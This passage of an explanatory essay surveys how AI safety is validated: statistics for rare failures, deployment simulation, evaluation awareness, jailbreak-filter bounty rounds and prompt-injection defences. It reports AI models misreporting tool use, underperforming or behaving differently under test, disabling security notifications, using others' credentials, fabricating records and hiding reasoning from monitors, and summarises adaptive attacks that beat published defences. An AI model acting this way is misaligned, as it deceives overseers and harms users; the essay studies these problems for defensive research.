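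The proofs were apparently cheap to find. According to OpenAI's text, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computation needed to find the solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without success. The figure also excludes the Lean versions, which the model wrote afterwards. Even if the true cost is many times higher, it is very small compared with the 11 person-years that people spent on seL4.

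This doesn't yet show that AI can verify large programs cheaply. A mathematical argument can be deep without having many parts, whereas a kernel has thousands of details that must all fit together. Developers also have to repair the proof whenever they change the code. ARIA's new projects will help show how much of this work AI can take over. Still, the cost of proof is falling fast, and that cost was the main reason engineers reserved formal verification for small and critical programs.

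Writing specifications is not getting easier in the same way. OpenAI chose problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, so the system only had to find a proof. Even then, a person has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because a proof of a different statement would not solve it. No one has precisely stated most of the harms people worry about from AI. An AI system can draft specifications and search for strange cases that a draft permits, such as the bank paying twice, but someone still has to decide whether those cases are acceptable. World models have the same limitation, because checking whether a model of the human body is accurate requires measuring human bodies.

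Easily produced proofs help people hand safety work over to AI, because a small, simple program can check a proof and people don't have to trust the system that wrote it. Even if an AI system wanted to mislead its supervisors, they could rely on its correct proof that a piece of software never leaks a password, provided they had read the specification carefully. They couldn't rely in the same way on its opinion that the next model is honest, because nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

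## What tests before release can show

Because nobody can yet prove much about a language model, developers rely mainly on tests before releasing one. Unlike a proof, which covers every input, a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, so the developer has to judge what will happen on the rest. For rare failures, a short calculation shows how much uncertainty remains after a test finds none.

### The rule of three

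Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot will occasionally recommend a fatal combination of medicines. Testers ask it 10,000 questions, drawn at random from the kind that patients ask, and it never makes the mistake. If the chatbot makes the mistake with probability p on each question, it gets through one question safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent questions with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability at 5%:

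(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A chatbot with a higher failure rate than this would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 fatal recommendations in a billion uses. The true number could be zero, but a chatbot that makes the mistake 100,000 times in a billion uses would pass the test more than a third of the time. Testers would need 3 billion clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses.

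Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations and note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A sample of this size is good enough for many purposes, since a company can tolerate a chatbot that is rude in three conversations out of 100,000, but it is no use for a harm so bad that one case would be a disaster.

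The limit also applies only to the model the testers tried. If the developer retrains that model to remove a failure the testers found, or releases a new model, the earlier trials were of a different model, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again at zero.

A developer might hope to show instead that its training method is general, so that each safe model counts as one success for the method. But then n is the number of models. Four safe models in a row, treated as four independent trials, are compatible with a method that fails on up to 53% of later models. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n, so this figure comes from solving the equation exactly.)

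### Two results from 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control airliners. Regulators wanted such systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could measure reliability this high with statistical methods.

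Butler and Finelli also looked at a popular way to avoid so much testing, in which several teams write the same program separately so that one version's mistakes don't matter if the others are right. Testers can easily measure a failure rate of one hour in 1,000. If three versions each fail at that rate and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming that such rare failures are independent would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

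Defence in depth has the same problem. A developer with three safeguards that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 can't multiply the rates and claim that together they miss one in a billion, because a request disguised well enough to pass one safeguard may also pass the other two. The layers still help, but testing each one separately doesn't show how much.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a rational observer should believe after watching a system run. If she starts with no strong opinion about its failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Other evidence, such as a partial proof or the record of similar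 products, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to justify claiming that complex software would fail only once in a billion hours.

Both papers were about what engineers can know before a system enters service, and neither denied that the system might turn out to be extremely reliable. Airliners full of software have flown safely for decades since then, but this doesn't show that the papers were too pessimistic. Much of today's confidence in those airliners comes from the hours they have flown with passengers on board.

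### Why AI is harder to test than aircraft software

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of later use, which developers of language models can rarely arrange. The questions patients ask today don't include those they will ask once they have discovered new uses for the chatbot, connected it to their medical records or talked to it for three hours. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same 100 questions are worth much closer to 100 trials than to 10,000.

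Attackers make rare failures more dangerous because they choose their inputs. Suppose only one question in a billion, with some strange wording, makes the chatbot explain how to poison someone. A random test will almost certainly miss that question, and ordinary users will hardly ever ask it. But an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works, then post it online for anyone to copy. Testers can infer very little about how long that search will take from the failure rate on random questions.

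Finally, the arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. That isn't always true even of ordinary machines. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions only during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

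### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each trial. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might answer a question safely 999,999 times and dangerously once. A tester who asks the question once will almost certainly see a safe answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of the dangerous answer. For a particular answer, researchers can calculate this by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, even if the model never produces that answer.

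Most questions have a negligible chance of getting a dangerous answer from a model, but a few have a much higher chance. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-10^9 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10^6 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so a curve of the kind they fitted would predict an exponent of about 2.7 for the worst of 100,000 questions, or roughly one chance in 460. They reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

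This method lets researchers estimate how common a failure is before they have seen one. They must still know which behaviour to look for, and the later questions must still come from the same source as the tested ones.

### Deployment Simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI try to make the test questions more realistic. They take past conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader, also a language model, checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The same grader then checks real conversations with the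 released model, so the company can see how accurate the forecast was.

They tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had already updated their method after that model's release. The other three tests were retrospective.

The simulations were good at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common, getting the direction right 84% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, little better than chance. The simulations' estimates of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real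 ones.

Williams and colleagues had predicted, however, that their simulation would beat the naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Overall it didn't, because many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

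The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if they had reproduced the real environment perfectly. They regard these differences as a fixable engineering problem.

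Realistic tests will be harder to build for AI agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A developer can't run an untested agent on real files, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and to records of what real tools had returned. Another model then tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. When the simulator had neither the code nor the records, its transcripts passed as real 11.6% of the time. With both, they passed 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

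Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were still informative about ordinary conversation, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents. The best evidence about how a model will behave after release therefore comes from data that only its developer has.

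Tests before release can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, but acknowledge that this won't help if a new model can do things that nobody asked the old one to do.

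Deployment Simulation is still an improvement, because it replaces a vague claim that a model has passed its tests with a forecast that can turn out wrong. It is also the closest thing here to a general method, though it measures safety rather than producing it. So far the evidence for it comes from one series of models, and the company that made them also did the grading.

### Evaluation awareness

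Williams and colleagues also used real conversations because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models could already recognize tests fairly well in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

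By 2026 the traditional tests had become easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated conversations were much harder to spot, and GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones.

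The usual fear is that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and badly after release. There is some evidence for this. According to Gravity7's personal essay *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also considers the possibility that models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

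An OpenAI study published on 3 November 2026 found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use. The news site Infobae reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

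Infobae reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. But Hsu and Arnesen think that what mattered was the purpose the models attributed to the test. The success rate was 61.3% in attempts where a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% where it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection.

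An agent trying to pass a test could act differently depending on what it thinks is being tested. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and finds a note in one folder warning against deleting the folder. If the agent thinks the test is whether it heeds warnings, it stops. If it thinks the test is whether it resists prompt injection, it treats the note as an attacker's trick and deletes the folder.

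The inferred purpose may not have caused the difference between those two success rates, since some situations may be both easier to read correctly and easier to handle. Hsu and Arnesen got much better evidence that the purpose matters by experimentally changing what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one substantially lowered the rate.

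Hsu and Arnesen warn that they could only roughly match the test cases with real ones, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The rough matching is the more serious problem. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those programmers see in practice, some of the gap would exist even for a model that did not distinguish tests from real use. This problem affects the experiment less, because it compares models on the same test with different instructions.

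Gravity7 quotes a finding by Google DeepMind researchers that Gemini doesn't reliably behave better when it recognises that a scenario is artificial, and that it took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle. By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often on one task after being told that it was in a benchmark.

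Models behaved better in real use than in OpenAI's test, but a developer can't assume that its tests are too pessimistic. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and on what the model infers is being tested. If every test exaggerated safety by ten points, developers could subtract ten points, but an error that changes sign from one test to the next is much harder to correct.

### OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment

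A month later, on 3 December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it tries to deal with this in *How we measure alignment* and acknowledged that none of them is enough alone.

The most familiar method is a fixed set of tests. When OpenAI finds a failure, it often builds a test for it and runs that test on later models to check whether the problem has come back. It did this, for example, after a long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. Fixed tests are good for comparing models. Even in the November study, where the test got absolute success rates wrong, models that scored higher tended to do better in real use. But fixed tests cover only the failures somebody has already thought of, and models get better at recognising the tests. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

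The second approach is to watch models during training and in real work, including work inside the company. This reveals behavior that test designers would not have thought of. One user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover automatic security notifications and switched them off. However, the company sees only what its monitors can detect, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Its own researchers also use AI differently from most customers. A safeguard that blocks a harmful action also prevents anyone from learning what the model would have done next.

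OpenAI says Deployment Simulation makes these observations easier to compare, since different models can continue the same conversations. It also warns, more prominently than in the earlier paper, that if the simulated tools return something inconsistent, a model may notice that the environment is artificial and change its behaviour, even though the original task came from a real user.

The third approach uses other AI agents as auditors, with a large amount of computing power, to try to make a model misbehave. They change the task and the environment after each attempt. OpenAI says its auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This is the only one of the three approaches that searches for rare failures. But finding one such case in a million increasingly contrived attempts doesn't show how often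 it would happen to a customer. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on the post, the results also depend on the auditors' access and resources. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be safe or they may not have searched thoroughly enough.

These approaches partly make up for one another's limits. An auditor can discover a failure, a fixed test can track it from one model to the next, and records of real use can show how common it is. All of this requires people to invent more realistic environments and better auditors as models improve. OpenAI says evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Testing is therefore "ongoing" in the more demanding of the two senses, because researchers have to keep developing new tests as well as rerunning old ones.

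### Validation without a theory

A good theory would reduce the need for testing. Engineers don't test a bridge with every combination of lorries, because they understand steel well enough to calculate the effect of the untested ones. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of generalisation that explains how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* that no satisfactory theory of this kind exists and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. As an example of what can go wrong, Pachocki describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits, against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Nobody had a theory for predicting which limits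 would hold.

Pachocki concludes that the ability to check alignment techniques by experiment is "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves". Although checking a model doesn't make it safer, a laboratory with a poor training method and excellent tests would find out that its model was dangerous and could hold it back. If a laboratory had an excellent method but poor tests, its model would be safe, but nobody would have good reason to believe it, and the laboratory would release its next model just as confidently if the method had stopped working. The first laboratory is in the better position, provided that it really does hold the model back. Pachocki's argument depends on that condition, and he calls for voluntary slowdowns and for compulsory safety standards that outside auditors would enforce.

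One of the main ways to check a model is getting weaker. Modern models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring it. If training rewards only the result, a model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought. If training also punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and follow the bad plan anyway. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning. Since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it has also hidden the raw reasoning from users, partly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

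Pachocki says OpenAI's evaluations show that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages, so it is hard to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes researchers can slow the decline and combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that directly examine activity inside the network.

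If he is right, other tests will get worse too. Hsu and Arnesen read what models wrote to learn what the models took a test to be about, and Williams and colleagues' graders read the chain of thought when looking for deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader, their average error on such misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides how unsure it is, roughly tripled. Developers would therefore lose the most accuracy on failures that involve hiding something, which ordinary tests are also worst at finding.

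People who want to hand safety research over to AI would first have to decide whether to trust it, using the tests they have now. Pachocki, for example, wants an automated researcher to work on alignment and thinks a theory of generalisation may need its help, so people would have to make that decision before they had the theory. They could check some of the researcher's work independently. If it proposed a theory, they could train a few hundred small models and see whether the theory predicted how each behaved in new situations. They would still have to judge whether a theory that worked for small models also worked for the largest ones.

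## Experiments in which attackers test safeguards

Developers pay people to attack a safeguard, repair the weaknesses those people find, and invite them to try again. This tests how long the safeguard can withstand a persistent attacker, which random tests reveal little about. If each repair makes the next weakness much harder to find, repeated rounds may eventually produce a system that almost nobody can break. Developers will have to keep making repairs indefinitely if finding new weaknesses continues to take the same effort.

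### One round of attack and repair

A round of testing starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what she wants and what she can do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These rounds tested filters against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is an outsider who can send the model any text and wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She is looking for a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, because she needs help with a whole project and a jailbreak that gets her one answer is of little use.

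The organisers then need to decide how much time and money to put into the attacks, since a safeguard that survives an afternoon of attacks may not survive a month. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack and gave testers free access to the model. In the round against its final design, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts.

These experiments also need an agreed definition of success. Anthropic set eight target questions and had a language model list the important points in an unguarded model's answer to each. An attack succeeded on a question if the guarded model's answer scored at least half as well against that list as the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that succeeds on all eight is a universal jailbreak.

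Anthropic's older system had one filter for requests and another for answers. Testers found answers that looked harmless unless the filter also saw the request, so Anthropic replaced the request filter with one that reads the request and answer together.

Finally, testers attack the repaired system. In later rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on more of them. These changes probably improved the test, but they also made its results harder to compare with earlier ones.

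### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a new defence only against existing attacks, which its designers may have known about while they built it. This shows whether the defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can read about the defence and design a new attack. Computer security follows a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography and assumes that the enemy knows how a system works, because a defence that relies on keeping its design secret fails once the enemy learns the design.

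In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the team reported success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

The researchers used several kinds of attack, all of which follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and revises them. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and another scored them, with a limit of 800 attempts. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for a share of $20,000.

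Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with the 2% its designers had reported. Their success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Their attack also got past Data Sentinel, a detector that relies on a secret key, in every trial, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

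A defence called MELON was easier to beat when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, something other than the user's request must have prompted them, and MELON raises the alarm. On one model, an automated attacker that didn't know about MELON beat it 76% of the time, while an attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

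The results below are for agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The figures for the old attack are Nasr and colleagues' own measurements, not the original claims.

| Defence | Tasks the agent completes | Success of an old attack | Success of the new attack | Median attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
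| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Two defences, MELON and PIGuard, stopped the old attack completely, but the new one beat both most of the time. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, did best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. It also more than tripled the number of attempts an attacker needed, to 46, but a program can make hundreds. Results also varied by model. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the new attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust.

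Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers every advantage, including the confidence scores of the filters they were trying to fool. They tested whether a defence could fail and didn't measure the resources a criminal would need to break it. This is the right way to test a claim that attacks almost never work, but it is too harsh for judging whether a filter is worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

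Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks were also less effective than human attackers. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had tried, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while each combination was broken by at least one person in the competition. A developer whose defence survives automated attack therefore can't conclude that it would survive a determined human. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

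Raw success rates can also mislead because they depend on who is attacking. In the competition, 23.8% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly, and the mix of attackers may have differed between the two versions.

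Most of the twelve defences were research proposals that nobody had repaired after a serious attack. The study therefore shows that designers' first claims are unreliable, but it doesn't show that repeated repair fails. Testing that would require a defence that its developers have attacked and rebuilt several times.

### Anthropic's filters, round after round

Anthropic's filters have been through more published rounds of testing than most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which started from a "constitution", a written account of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Anthropic used language models to generate a large set of examples from the constitution, then trained the request filter and the answer filter on those examples. If a new threat appears, the company can amend the constitution and retrain the filters.

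This version added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real users' requests, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use. They rebuilt it and compared it with three newer designs.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Computing cost relative to the first row | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
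| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the final design is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the numbers it uses. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second filter, itself a language model, and the system then combines the two scores. (The theorem about external filters doesn't cover a probe like this.)

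The final design needs less than a twentieth of the computing power that the older filters did, and during a month of real traffic it would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been attempts to get dangerous information, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. If it were as easy to break as the older filters, testers would on average have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older filters' rate. But the questions and rewards changed between rounds, and the designs protected different Claude models, so the filters may not account for all of the difference.

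The time testers needed didn't improve steadily either. They estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the older filters took an average of 27 hours, and that the one against the single filter took 100. They estimated an average of 33 hours for high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage design, and 30 hours for the only one in the final design.

The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools, which the testers in the programme may not have had.

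A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions while using two of the disguises that had fooled the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get much less competent help, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

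These rounds come closer to a general method than anything in the study of twelve defences. Anthropic has protected several models with the same basic method, training filters on examples generated from a constitution. But it had to redesign the filters after testers found ways round them, which took new research as well as routine upkeep. The team also found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through, much as bugs in unverified code had broken systems with proofs.

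### Never broken or too costly to break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to beat them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's testers took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. On another system, released six months later, they took more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

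This forty-fold increase is real progress, but it comes from two systems and isn't an industry trend. AISI also found large differences between systems released at about the same time. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to break. Even within a single model, safeguards were usually much stronger against biological misuse than against misuse in other subjects.

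Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. If so, a developer can't expect better models alone to solve the problem, and one that stops working on safeguards may fall behind.

More recent tests found large differences between developers' models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on four leading models. Its July press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those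 models above $14,200.

FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it used basic attacks that others had already published. Its result for the two strongest models doesn't mean nobody can break them. AISI, whose experts invent new attacks when old ones fail, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report.

The claim that a safeguard takes too much effort for most attackers to break is more useful than the claim that it has never been broken. A developer can measure that effort and compare it with how much different attackers would put in, while a record of no breaks only covers past attempts and depends on who made them. A safeguard that takes an expert 100 hours to jailbreak will stop casual attackers and most criminals, but it won't stop a government.

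Once somebody has spent the 100 hours on a jailbreak, she can publish it, and other people can copy it in minutes. But a real attack is harder than the tests suggest when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can watch for the jailbreak, block it and ban the accounts that use it. It can also notice someone who makes thousands of suspicious attempts, which testers in a bounty programme don't have to worry about.

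These safeguards don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. An attacker who can't break the best-protected system may choose another one. Still, AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities and give society time to prepare. A safeguard can serve that purpose even if someone eventually breaks it.

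### Why prompt injection isn't like SQL injection

Prompt injection might be a better candidate for a permanent solution, because programmers already have one for SQL injection. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by name. If a careless programmer inserts whatever the user types into a database command, nothing in the command marks which part the programmer wrote.

A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the name. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before it handles the name. If someone types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a patient with that text as their name and finds nobody.

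SQL injection still happens on sites where someone built queries by joining text together instead of using parameterized queries, which prevent it. Memory-safe programming languages offer similar protection against buffer overflows.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may have no such remedy. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that current language models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data. A model that summarises an email receives the developer's instructions and the email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. The developer can label the email as containing no instructions, but the label is just more text. The model has learned to pay attention to such labels, but an attacker may find wording that overrides them.

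David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that he advises them to limit the damage instead. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it can't email a bank statement to a stranger.

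OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. The article also describes one of OpenAI's own tests, in which a user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a letter of resignation.

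OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which people keep fighting but don't expect to eliminate. It used reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker that looks for new weaknesses in Atlas. When the attacker finds one, ITPro reports, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. This is more promising than training on a fixed list of old attacks, which failed badly in tests by Nasr and colleagues. They point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks as the model learned. Even then, it protected models only against the kinds of attack used in training.

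### How often prompt injection succeeds

The security firm Gray Swan has run some of the largest tests of prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan organised with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Competitors had to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. The 464 competitors made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all.

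Another Gray Swan test shows that attackers are much more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. For some rival models, success rates were as high as 92%.

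If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate is much lower, so some cases must be far harder to break than others. This is encouraging for a developer who can find out what the hard cases have in common, but it doesn't help much against an attacker who can look for easy targets.

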